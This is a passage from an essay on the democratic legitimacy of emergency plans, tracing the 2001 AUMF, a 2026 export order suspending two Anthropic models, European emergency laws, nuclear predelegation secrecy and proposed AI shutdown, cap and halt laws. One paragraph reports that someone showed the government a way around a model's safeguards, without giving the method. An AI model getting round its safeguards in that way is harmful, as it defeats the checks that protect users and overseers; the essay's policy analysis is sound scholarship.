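- Detention. A month into the war in Afghanistan, President George W. Bush cited the law in ordering the detention of suspected al-Qaeda members, most of whom went to Guantanamo Bay. The Council on Foreign Relations recounts how the Supreme Court upheld the power to detain enemy fighters in 2004, as a "fundamental incident" of using force.
- Surveillance. By early 2006, Grimmett reports, the president and his lawyers were citing the law as authority to monitor suspected terrorists' electronic communications without approval from the special court that normally grants it.
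- New enemies. Bradley and Goldsmith (2017), in *Obama's AUMF Legacy*, describe al-Qaeda affiliates appearing in Iraq, Yemen, Syria and Somalia, followed by the rise of the Islamic State. The Obama administration applied the law to the Islamic State in 2014, although al-Qaeda had publicly broken with the group.
- New places. The Nation cites research by Stephanie Savell of Brown University, who counted 22 countries in which the government had formally invoked the law over two decades.

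Each extension of the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force (AUMF) was easier to defend than all of them together. If the law covers al-Qaeda, it seems reasonable to cover a group fighting beside it. It then seems a small step to cover a branch of that group in another country, or a faction that breaks away from the branch. After several steps, the president may be using a law about those who carried out the 2001 attacks to fight people who were children at the time. According to Goldsmith (2026), in *The 25th Anniversary of the 2001 AUMF*, many members of Congress had believed they were authorizing force only against those with an actual connection to the attacks.

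The 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force is still in effect, and presidents have cited it dozens of times (Bomboy 2026, *Looking Back*). Dixon (2026) argues in *It's Time to Repeal the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force* that successive administrations have stretched the law "beyond any reasonable interpretation." The law professor Steve Vladeck assigns much of the responsibility to Congress, which acquiesced by leaving the text unchanged.

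Goldsmith gives Congress more credit. He thinks the law matters less today, partly because presidents have found other legal grounds for using force, and partly because Congress has quietly approved and managed the fight against terrorists by other means. If he is right, later legislators did consent to much of what presidents did, which is a fair reply to anyone who thinks Congress was simply deceived. But these later approvals were also quiet, so they help satisfy the minimalist standard and do little for someone who wants the public to have understood what Congress was approving.

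A minimalist can add that voters have had a chance every two years to punish members of Congress for leaving the law alone. The case is more awkward for people who hope that public attention will prevent drift, because the law drifted even though hardly any vote in American history took place before a more attentive public. But people were paying attention to the attacks and the danger of another, and few had a reason to ask what "organizations" might mean in 2014. To prevent the drift, the public would have had to pay attention to the text at the start and again each time it acquired a new meaning.

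### An export law becomes an off switch

The Commerce Department moved much faster in June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a directive to cut off foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones on short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to the company, the recall affected a model available to hundreds of millions of people.

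The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had shown the government a way around Fable's safeguards, and argued that the method revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. The government may have had a better case than it put in writing. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the department's finding of risk some factual basis.

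The legal basis was much weaker. The department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Congress passed the act as part of an annual defense bill, as the federal district court in Washington noted in *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2020). Under this law, officials regularly tell companies by private letter that they need a license to sell to a particular buyer, such as a Chinese chip firm that may be helping develop weapons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

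It was also unclear whether anyone had exported anything. Someone who types a question into an AI model receives an answer, not the model itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore finds the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain." The Commerce Department had itself advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that giving people remote access to software was not an export. Mayer Brown adds that a bill to let the department regulate remote access was still pending in Congress, which suggests that its sponsors thought existing law didn't give the department this power.

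On June 26 the department let some trusted American organizations use Mythos 5 again. After Anthropic added safeguards, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30 (the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*). The company restored access to Fable on July 1. Bove (2026) calls the result a fragile truce in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. A customer with employees in Canada had sued but dropped the case once access returned, so that lawsuit did not resolve whether the order was lawful (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*).

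Congress examined the order only after it was issued. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, said that no other agency had reviewed the letter and that none was required to (S&P Global, 2026). The committee's senior Democrat complained that major policies were being issued in private letters to single companies, and a Texas Republican asked whether Congress should scrutinize the bureau's policies before funding more enforcement. Kessler said companies now knew that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate. The hearing ended without a vote to approve the order, condemn it or change the law.

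In *Binding the Bound*, Weiss summarizes the view of two American law professors, Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, that in an emergency the executive often uses "old statutes enacted in different circumstances, and for different reasons." They conclude that legal limits on emergency power mostly fail. The June order supports their claim about old statutes, but it also gives a reason to write a proper plan. Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected that this order hadn't come through a transparent process set out in statute.

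### A careful plan that the government passed over

Britain already had a plan with many of the protections that the American examples lack. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations on almost any subject if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. The need must be urgent, and each measure must be proportionate to the threat. Ministers can't use the regulations to ban strikes, conscript people or amend the Human Rights Act. The regulations lapse seven days after ministers put them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and Parliament can also amend them. Even approved regulations expire after 30 days, and ministers must make new ones if they want to extend the measures.

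A pandemic is an obvious use for such a law, but in 2020 the government used others. It imposed England's first lockdown under a 1984 public health act, which let ministers act first and gave Parliament 28 days to approve, not counting recesses. The House of Commons, which could not amend the regulations, approved them on May 4, more than five weeks after they took effect on March 26. The government also took a new Coronavirus Act through Parliament in under a week.

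Ministers gave a legal reason for not using the 2004 Act. The Act is a last resort, available only when existing laws are too slow or too weak, and the government said it had seen the virus coming early enough to legislate. Legal scholars such as Andrew Blick and Clive Walker thought ministers could have used the Act and should have, because it would have given Parliament more control. The last-resort condition, meant to reserve the Act for extreme cases, also gave ministers a reason to prefer powers with weaker safeguards.

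Time limits and votes in a shutdown law restrain an official only when the official acts under that law. If Congress passed a well-designed AI shutdown law but left the Commerce Department free to send another letter under the export statute, a Secretary in a hurry could send the letter instead. A plan therefore has to specify which other powers officials may no longer use for the same purpose.

### A precise plan that still failed

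The problems so far have come from vague laws or from officials avoiding precise ones. Germany's Aviation Security Act, which parliament passed in 2004, had neither fault. The year before, a man had stolen a small plane and threatened to crash it into a skyscraper in Frankfurt. The act allowed the military, on the defense minister's order, to shoot down an aircraft if someone intended to use it to kill people and there was no other way to stop it. Parliament debated the law openly, the press covered it, and the federal president signed it while publicly doubting that it was constitutional.

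In February 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the power, partly because the constitution did not then allow the armed forces to use military weapons in such a case. More fundamentally, the court held that shooting down a hijacked plane to save people on the ground would treat the innocent passengers and crew as mere objects and violate their right to life and human dignity. The judges also worried that a minister would have only minutes to decide, on reports that might be wrong.

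Defenders of the law had suggested that anyone who boards a plane accepts the risk of hijacking, and so implicitly consents to the military shooting the plane down if it is hijacked. The court dismissed this as an unrealistic fiction. Passengers could have read the law before they flew, but that did not amount to agreeing to die under it. The same reasoning counts against the claim that a user consented to a shutdown by continuing to use an AI system after Congress had passed the shutdown law.

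An AI shutdown would rarely involve the state killing anyone deliberately, so the ruling isn't an argument against shutdown powers in general. But it shows that advance approval has limits, however much attention voters pay. The passengers would have had the same complaint even if every German voter had studied the Act and most had supported it. A shutdown plan comes closest to this case if officials know that certain patients will die when a system is shut down and make no attempt to provide a backup.

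In 2013, the court ruled on related parts of the Act and held that the whole cabinet had to authorize any use of the armed forces in a disaster of this kind. The defense minister could not act alone, even in an urgent case.

### Rising majorities

If attention is usually lacking when a legislature adopts a plan, a law might at least force the legislature to return to it. Fossum and Lord (2023), in *A democratic audit for Europe in times of emergency*, argue that where public control is difficult during an emergency, it has to come before or after. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a way to force repeated votes on detention powers after a terrorist attack, which he called a "supermajoritarian escalator." The executive could act alone for about a week. After that, the emergency powers would lapse unless the legislature renewed them every two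 months, by a larger majority each time.

The table applies this to a U.S. House in which all 435 members vote.

| Renewal | Share needed | Votes needed | Opponents who could end the powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | More than half | 218 | 218 |
| Second | 60% | 261 | 175 |
| Third | 70% | 305 | 131 |
| Every later one | 80% | 348 | 88 |

Ackerman's plan follows the logic of Buchanan and Tullock's two costs, which favored giving the decision to one official on the first day and to a large majority later. If legislators do nothing, the power ends under Ackerman's plan, whereas the 2001 authorization continues. Renewing that authorization every two months, as Ackerman's plan would require, would have taken about 150 votes by September 2026, and one-fifth of the House could have ended it at any vote from the fourth onwards.

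The escalator could also draw attention to a law that would otherwise go unnoticed. Bennett observed that reporters cover an issue when officials fight about it. A small party that can end an emergency has a reason to start a fight, and the government has to answer in public to win enough votes. Some voters would then hear of the original law for the first time.

Repeated votes can become routine, though. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, the French parliament extended a state of emergency six times, and it ended only after a new law had made several of the powers permanent. An escalator would not have prevented that law unless it also covered ordinary laws with the same effect. Weiss points to another weakness in how legislatures vote on emergencies. During the pandemic, most American states' emergency laws let legislatures only continue or end an emergency as a whole, so members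 who wanted schools open but large gatherings banned could not vote for that combination. Weiss proposes a fast-track vote on the governor's actual policies. A similar procedure would let Congress keep a shutdown in place but exempt hospitals.

The United States has tried a simpler automatic limit. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president who sends forces into hostilities without approval must withdraw them after about 60 days unless Congress agrees. Goldsmith's testimony to the House of Representatives (2021) describes how this limit failed. Presidents' lawyers read the 60 days as permission to fight for that long, and read "hostilities" so narrowly that many operations never triggered the limit. They also interpreted Congress's authorizations so broadly that the limit became irrelevant. Waldron's point about the rope applies here, because the executive decided how strict its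 own limit was. An escalator would need a court or some other outside body to declare that a deadline had passed.

The escalator has very little effect in a brief emergency. The June order lasted 18 days, so Congress would have voted on it once under Ackerman's timetable. The plan also assumes that a power can safely lapse, which may be false if a dangerous model can come back online after 88 members vote against renewal.

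### Acting first and asking afterwards

In 2007 the German defense minister, Franz Josef Jung, said that he would order pilots to shoot down a hijacked plane despite the court's ruling if there was no other way to protect the population. Oren Gross, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, had already tried to explain how a democracy should treat such an official. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), Gross argues that laws written to fit emergencies tend to stay and spread, so that yesterday's exception becomes today's ordinary rule. Gross would keep the ordinary law as it is and accept that officials may sometimes have to break it. The process has three stages:

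1. The official believes that only an unlawful act can prevent a catastrophe, and does it.
2. The official openly admits what happened and why.
3. The public decides, directly or through representatives, juries or prosecutors, whether to ratify the act. If it refuses, the official faces the ordinary consequences, which may include prison.

The risk at the third stage is supposed to make officials hesitate at the first. A Secretary who might go to prison for an unnecessary shutdown would want to be very sure that it was needed.

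Abraham Lincoln came close to following this model in 1861. After the Civil War began, he enlarged the army and navy without the approval the Constitution required. In July he told Congress that he had acted, "whether strictly legal or not," believing it would ratify his measures. In August Congress passed a law approving his military orders as if it had authorized them in advance. Lincoln had explained himself in public, and legislators knew what they were voting on.

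Officials skipped the second stage with the June export order. The Commerce Department said that the export statute allowed what it had done, not that it had broken the law for a good cause, so it had no need to ask for forgiveness. Officials who stretch a statute can thus avoid public attention both before and after they act, because Congress never debated the power and they don't have to admit to breaking the law.

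For ratification to work, refusing it must also have consequences. In June 2026 the Senate joined the House in voting to end American hostilities against Iran. Zengerle (2026), in *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*, reports that this was the first time since 1973 that both chambers had approved directing a president to withdraw forces from hostilities. Finucane and Bridgeman (2026), in *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One*, describe President Trump as defying Congress. PBS News' *Senate to vote on war powers resolution to halt military action* (2026) reported that the war was still going on in late September, with another Senate vote approaching. The public was paying attention by then, since the price of gasoline had become an issue in the midterm campaign. Public attention and an explicit refusal from both chambers did not stop the war in those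 three months.

Even a sincere ratification can be a bad guide to whether an act was right. People judge by results, but if no disaster follows a shutdown, its supporters will say it worked and its critics will say it was needless. Majorities may also forgive wrongs done to a minority. In February 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt signed the order that the army used to remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast, and within about a month Congress made disobedience a crime. In 1988 Congress apologized and paid each survivor $20,000. The second judgment was much better, but it came 46 years later, after many of the people who were owed it had died. Gross's model would work better if the public had to decide after the fear had passed and had to hear from the people who suffered.

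Whether later attention can make up for its earlier absence depends on which standard of authorization applies. Minimalists don't object to the missing attention, so for them there is nothing to repair. On the trustee standard, a renewal vote can repair much of the problem, because it makes current members answerable for a plan they inherited and gives them a record of how officials have used it. Ackerman's escalator does this well because members can't avoid the vote.

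On the deliberative standard, approval after the fact mainly helps justify later uses of a law. If the country seriously debates a shutdown law after its first use and decides to keep it, people have a much better reason to accept the second shutdown. They can also conclude that the first one was justified, but the Secretary who ordered it could not rely on a debate that hadn't happened yet. Similarly, a surgeon who operates on an unconscious patient needs some justification other than the approval she may give later. The Secretary's justification would have to come from the urgency of the danger and from how well the law limited what he could do.

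The user who lost a week's income may accept the explanation she hears in that debate and still want to be compensated for the loss. Ackerman proposes that the government compensate innocent people it detains in an emergency, and a shutdown law could promise something similar to people who lose a service through no fault of their own. The legislature would have to estimate the cost when it passed the law, which would give its members a reason to consider people like her before the Secretary used the power.

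## Secret plans and the publicity condition

The user who first heard of the shutdown law from a notice could have looked it up beforehand. But the public can't look up some contingency plans, because the government keeps them secret. Nobody can blame the public for ignoring a plan it isn't allowed to see, so anyone who thinks a secret plan is legitimate has to explain why the secrecy is legitimate too.

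### Kant's test and Thompson's condition

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with publicity. One of his examples is a large state that plans to annex a small neighbor. If it announced this principle, other states would unite against it, so it has to keep the principle secret. Kant thought that a principle that would arouse everyone's resistance must be unjust. However, a principle can pass this publicity test and still be unjust, because a ruler too strong for anyone to resist can announce it openly.

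Kant's test applies to principles, so it need not condemn a harmless secret such as the time of a surprise fire drill. A school can announce that it holds such drills without saying when.

Thompson (1999), in *Democratic Secrecy*, describes a dilemma for democracies in which citizens can't judge policies they can't see, yet some policies they might want would fail if officials disclosed them. Officials can soften the conflict by revealing a secret later, or by revealing the general policy now and withholding the particulars. But someone still has to decide how long to wait and how much to withhold. Thompson therefore requires "second-order publicity", which means that the government must justify its secrecy through a process that is not itself secret. A city council can meet this condition by publicly debating whether the police may use unmarked cars, without publishing the license plates.

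An official's claim that secrecy is necessary does not meet the publicity condition. In *Necessary but Illegitimate*, the political philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska argues that appeals to necessity do not make executive secrecy legitimate. One reason to agree is that the official making the claim is often the one secrecy protects from criticism.

Thompson's condition also depends on how much the public description reveals. It should at least be specific enough for people who would object to the plan to see that they have reason to. Someone who dislikes unmarked police cars can tell that the council is proposing to use them, but she could not if it had announced only "special traffic measures."

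### Nuclear orders in the 1964 election

President Dwight Eisenhower wanted the United States to be able to respond if a Soviet attack killed him or cut his communications. According to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), he approved guidelines in 1957 and detailed instructions in late 1959. These let a few top commanders use nuclear weapons on their own authority in certain emergencies. Presidents John F. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson kept the arrangement.

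State Department and Pentagon officials drafted the instructions, and Eisenhower tightened the wording to guard against reckless or accidental use. The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* summarizes a February 1957 version, which allowed commanders to use only necessary weapons, only against military targets, and required them to report to the president immediately. The order to the bomber command, in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, made the authority "effective only until it is possible to communicate with the President."

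Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, reports that Eisenhower wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and wanted each to certify that he had shown them to nobody. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles expected the instructions to leak to allied governments, which might then restrict the use of the weapons or expel American forces. The allies had reason to care, because the American commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first if Soviet-bloc troops overwhelmed American forces in West Germany without using them. Dulles's worry comes close to Kant's sign of injustice, because he expected resistance from people the plan would endanger.

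American voters came close to debating the question in 1964, when Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate, argued that presidents should delegate some nuclear authority. In his *Remarks in Cadillac Square, Detroit* (1964), President Johnson said that no president could "divest himself of the responsibility for such a decision," though he had approved updated instructions to the commanders less than six months earlier. The National Security Archive recounts that Johnson denied having delegated any nuclear authority. On September 22 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson did not correct the record.

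During the campaign, Time's *Nation* section reported that Johnson had already delegated the authority, and that a congressional committee had received written notice in 1957 of plans to give NATO's commander such a power. But Johnson denied the delegation, so voters had to guess whom to believe. The government had never publicly justified keeping the delegation secret, so the secrecy failed Thompson's condition. A minimalist can correctly reply that voters were still free to remove Johnson, but on this issue they could choose only between a candidate who favored delegation and one who practiced it while denying it.

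Secrecy also shielded a dangerous mistake from public scrutiny. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) reports that, until October 1968, standing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. The orders applied even if the attack was accidental or conventional, and regardless of which country was responsible. Bundy's successor, Walt Rostow, told Johnson, "This was dangerous," and Johnson approved new orders the next day.

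Insiders did correct the mistake, and a public debate might have produced worse orders. But the secrecy constrained even the people who wrote top-secret studies of weaknesses in military communications. More reviewers might have found the problem sooner.

### Emergency orders awaiting a signature

Presidential emergency action documents are executive orders, proclamations and messages to Congress that officials draft in advance so a president can sign them as soon as an emergency begins. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, counts 56 in effect as of 2017. Earlier versions authorized the detention of "dangerous persons," censorship of the news and the suspension of habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court. Nobody outside the government knows whether the current ones do, because none has been declassified or leaked.

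The administration of George W. Bush reviewed the documents between 2004 and 2008. Bush's presidential library later released more than 500 pages about the review and withheld another 6,000 (Brennan Center, *New Documents Illuminate the President's Secret, Unchecked Emergency Powers*, 2022). One list of withheld items includes a two-page draft executive order called D-701 and four pages of comments on it, without revealing what the order would do (George W. Bush Presidential Library, 2022).

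The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele calls a secret "deep" if outsiders don't suspect that it exists, and "shallow" if they know that someone is keeping something from them. The emergency documents are now a shallow secret, which is an improvement because lawyers can request records about them and members of Congress can propose oversight. But one official description is only that they are designed "to implement extraordinary presidential authority in response to extraordinary situations." Someone who opposes detention without trial can't tell from this whether the documents provide for it. Disclosing the kind of plan is enough only if the description is much more specific.

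Publishing a law doesn't always show citizens how the government interprets it. During World War II, Congress let the president close or take over "any facility or station for wire communication" in a war or under threat of one. At least one emergency document was designed to put this statute into effect, and Bush's officials, who noted that the statute was "very broad," apparently added three more. Citizens can read the statute, but they can't find out whether the government thinks it covers the internet.

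An AI shutdown law could have the same defect. If the Secretary's lawyers interpreted "loss-of-control scenario" in a classified memo, the public could read the trigger but would not know how the government understood it.

Reporting the plans privately to a few legislators would partly satisfy the trustee standard, because elected representatives could at least use their judgment. The executive branch must report even its most sensitive covert operations to some members of Congress, but the Brennan Center finds no such duty for the emergency documents and no evidence that the relevant committees have seen them. Private reporting would do less to keep legislators answerable, because voters could not punish them for approving a bad plan if it stayed secret until they retired.

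### Guardians, consent and deterrence

Nuclear planning is the classic case for leaving decisions to a small group of experts. Robert Dahl, who took apart the idea of a presidential mandate, argued against this in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). Dahl thought Americans had in effect handed nuclear policy to what Plato called guardians, rulers who claim authority because they know better. The argument against guardians goes roughly like this:

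1. Guardians would need good moral judgment and a commitment to the public's interest, as well as technical knowledge.
2. Technical knowledge doesn't make anyone a better judge of moral questions, such as how many foreign civilians to put at risk.
3. Even the technical knowledge is limited, because nobody has experience of a war between nuclear powers.
4. Guardians who begin with good intentions may abuse their power if nobody can check them.

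Dahl allows citizens to delegate decisions to experts as long as they keep final control, like a patient who can change doctors. Secrecy weakens that control without citizens' consent. The orders of 1968 support this second claim, because a person needs no knowledge of missiles to ask why the United States should destroy China after a Soviet attack.

Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar at Harvard, goes further in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014). She argues that the Constitution makes war depend on the consent of many people, because Congress has to declare it and large numbers of citizens have to be willing to fight it. Both requirements slow a leader down. Nuclear weapons let a president and a few officers kill millions of people without meeting either requirement, so Scarry concludes that they are incompatible with democratic government. Making the plans public would not fix this, because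 the public would still have no say when a president decided to use the weapons.

Defenders of deterrence reply that a missile can arrive in about half an hour, so Congress would have no time to vote. An enemy who thought the United States had to debate before responding might be tempted to attack. On this view, the public consents in advance by electing legislators who fund the arsenal year after year, and it benefits from a threat that nobody has to carry out.

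This is a good reason not to require a vote during an attack, but it does little to justify hiding who can give the order. A threat deters only people who know about it or suspect it. Delegation could discourage a surprise attack on Washington only if Soviet leaders thought that American commanders might retaliate without the president. Deterrence is therefore a reason to announce that some authority has been delegated, though not to publish every detail.

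Once an emergency begins, consulting the public about an AI shutdown may be just as hard as consulting them about a nuclear attack, even though a shutdown is far less destructive and a company can challenge it in court. If people can consent only in advance, keeping the plan secret takes away their only chance to do so.

### What a government can reasonably hide

Operational details are usually the easiest secrets to justify. People seldom need them to decide whether a plan is acceptable, and disclosing them can do real damage. Keeping triggers, powers and limits secret is harder to justify, because they determine what the plan could do to someone. The table gives examples.

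| Plan | Can usually stay secret | Should usually be public |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear delegation | Codes and the positions of forces | That commanders may act without the president, and after what kinds of attack |
| Emergency action documents | Where officials would shelter | Whether an order allows detention without trial or closes down communications |
| AI testing | Test questions and software flaws that nobody has fixed | Which abilities bring a model under review, what the government may do next, and for how long |

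Some triggers are harder to publish. If a finance ministry announced the exact point at which it would freeze bank deposits, savers would withdraw their money just before that point was reached, which might cause the collapse the ministry feared. The ministry could still disclose that it may freeze deposits, how long a freeze could last and how much cash people could withdraw during it. A legislative committee could review the exact trigger in private, and the ministry could publish it once it was no longer in use.

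Officials also tend to hide more than they need to. The National Security Archive reports one series of decisions in which a government appeals panel reviewed 96 documents and overruled agencies' secrecy decisions on 81 of them. The Archive may have appealed the weakest decisions, so the panel would probably overrule a smaller share of all secrecy decisions. Burr describes reviewers who wrongly deleted the fact that the president controls the nuclear war plan, although the government had already made that fact public. That fact concerns who holds the power, which is what citizens most need to know.

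Delay can also make disclosure nearly useless for accountability. When the Archive published the first documents on nuclear delegation in 1998, Eisenhower had been dead for 29 years and Johnson for 25.

### A testing framework that the public can't read

The Trump administration's framework for testing AI models presents the same problem. It has a capability trigger, though it isn't a shutdown plan. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the president's executive order of June 2, requires agencies to set up a classified process for deciding which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before trusted partners, which the government helps choose, receive them.

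The administration finished the framework by its August deadline but did not plan to publish it. "Just because things are unclassified," an official said, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). People briefed on the text told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. Companies that have read it may therefore still be unsure what triggers it.

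Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued on September 1 to obtain the framework, its legal authority and the names of the participating companies (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government refused in a letter dated October 30. Officials withheld all 30 records they found, totaling 60 pages (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*). *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information) notes that they did so despite an agreement with the group in September.

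The government's case is stronger for some of these records than for others:

- Twenty-eight records identify partners cleared for early access to a model. Such a list could help an attacker choose targets, so keeping it secret is easy to defend.
- The framework itself is seven pages long. Parts of it may describe security measures, but the government has already gone over it with companies, and it presumably explains what the government may do.
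- The only record that the government cites on its legal authority is a draft executive order. Officials withheld it to protect internal advice and did not claim that releasing it would harm national security. This is the hardest secret to justify, since people can't contest a power without knowing its legal basis.

The classified threshold partly meets Thompson's condition, because the president announced in a published order that the process would be classified. But the public can't examine the judgment about risk behind the threshold. The secrecy of the framework fails the condition more clearly, because the order does not call for that secrecy and the official's remark hardly justifies it.

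The rules may need to be legitimate even if they are voluntary and formally bind nobody. The order says that it creates no licensing requirement, but ten days after the president signed it, the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models. Companies therefore have some reason to doubt that cooperation is optional. The rules also affect customers who didn't volunteer, since they have to wait for a model while trusted partners use it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

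### Confidential evidence for an AI shutdown

The AI Kill Switch Act, a draft in the U.S. Congress, does better on publicity because anyone can read its main triggers and powers. It would also require the government to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down. Its non-disclosure clause meets Thompson's condition in form, since Congress would have to approve the secrecy in a public vote.

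The clause still covers too much. It exempts from freedom-of-information laws, with no end date, all nonpublic information that companies submit, including the reports they would have to file within 15 days of learning of a covered incident. Confidentiality may encourage companies to report candidly, and some technical details could help attackers. But the same reports may contain the main evidence that the trigger occurred, so a user notified that she had lost a service might never be able to check why.

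Congress could fix this without exposing technical secrets. The clause doesn't cover the Secretary's own determination, so the law could require the Secretary to publish a version that explains what happened and which trigger applied. It could also end the confidentiality of company reports after a few years unless the Secretary gave a specific reason to extend it.

Companies also withhold evidence from published safety assessments. In November 2026, METR, an independent evaluator, assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative because publishing it might help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason, since faster development could bring a capability jump closer. METR saw the redacted evidence, so readers can still rely on its conclusion if they have grounds to trust METR.

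A government that halted a model on such evidence would need to offer more than the evaluator's reputation. It could have a second team examine the full record. Both teams could then state publicly what kinds of evidence they had left out, who had asked them to omit it, and whether the public evidence alone would support the same conclusion.

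## Which standard fits responses to a sudden AI capability jump

Suspending one AI model for a week would annoy most of its users and seriously harm a few. A national halt to training more capable models could last for years and would affect people who have never used AI. These plans may need different kinds of approval. Comparing four plans, from mild to extreme, shows where the minimalist, trustee and deliberative standards lead to different conclusions, and whether more drastic plans should have to meet stricter requirements.

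### Four plans compared

All four plans are laws that a national legislature might pass before any emergency:

- Suspension: after an AI system causes deaths or serious damage, a cabinet secretary can switch off that one model for up to seven days.
- Cap: a regulator can limit how much computing power companies devote to having AI improve AI, and can change the limit every quarter. The California bill from Bonta and Becker is similar.
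- Halt: once any model crosses a capability threshold, all training of more capable models in the country stops until the government lifts the order.
- Takeover: in an AI emergency, the government can take control of the leading models and the data centers that run them.

| | Suspension | Cap | Halt | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a later government undo it? | Yes, apart from harm done during the week | Mostly | Easily at first, less so as foreign rivals catch up | Only with difficulty |
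| How long does it last? | Seven days | Years, with quarterly changes | Until the government lifts it | Until the government gives up control |
| Who bears the burden? | Users of one model, possibly millions | A few companies, and anyone who would gain from faster progress | All developers of advanced AI, and anyone who would gain from better models | Every user, and the companies' owners and staff |
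| How much discretion does the trigger leave? | Little | A lot | Some or a lot, depending on the test | A lot |
| How soon must someone decide? | Within hours | Within months | Usually within weeks | Possibly within days |

The next table gives each standard's probable verdict.

| Plan | Minimalist | Trustee | Deliberative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Legitimate, with limits on its use near elections | Legitimate if legislators checked the trigger and arranged backups | Moderate version: published reasons are enough. Strict version: needs a debate first |
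| Cap | Legitimate | Legitimate if legislators set the aim and review the changes | Needs a debate about the aim, but not about the numbers |
| Halt | Legitimate if a later majority can end it | Needs regular renewal votes | Needs a wide public debate before adoption |
| Takeover | Doubtful, because it could protect incumbents | Illegitimate unless the law settles who controls the models and for how long | Needs a wide public debate, and probably a fresh one before any extension |

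### A week's suspension and a cap on self-improvement

The suspension is the easiest plan to justify because legislators decide almost everything that matters when they pass the law. A user who has reason to trust her representative therefore isn't deferring blindly in Lafont's sense. She may still lose a week's income, but she can find out the reason for the suspension.

The main danger is that a secretary could issue a new seven-day order every week, and so hold an indefinite shutdown power that nobody had voted for. The law should therefore require the legislature to approve a second order against the same model, unless a new incident occurs.

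A cap on self-improvement is harder to judge because its downsides are less visible. If a cap delays a cancer drug by two years, no patient will be told. The companies will know exactly how much computing power they can't use, so legislators will hear mostly from them. Under the trustee standard, legislators would still have to consider the patients, as well as the people a cap might save from a disaster.

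They would also have to decide what the cap is for. The law could say, for example, that companies must not train a new generation of models until independent evaluators have had 90 days to test the last one. The agency could then work out which limit on computing power would achieve this. If the law stated no aim, the agency would choose one and could change it 16 times in four years without another vote.

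The idea has some support inside the industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" among five principles for legislation. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which a cap would restrict, so voters might treat his support as a useful cue. But a leading company loses less from a cap if its rivals have to slow down too, which weakens the cue.

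### An indefinite halt

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled on September 23, 2026, comes close to an indefinite halt. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports penalties of up to 20 years in prison.

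The pause would begin as soon as the bill became law, so it isn't a contingency plan. The ban is more like one, because it applies when a system reaches a certain level of ability. The sponsors have described that level in different ways. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. An earlier announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence." A voter who read only the announcement would expect the ban to start later than one who read the summary.

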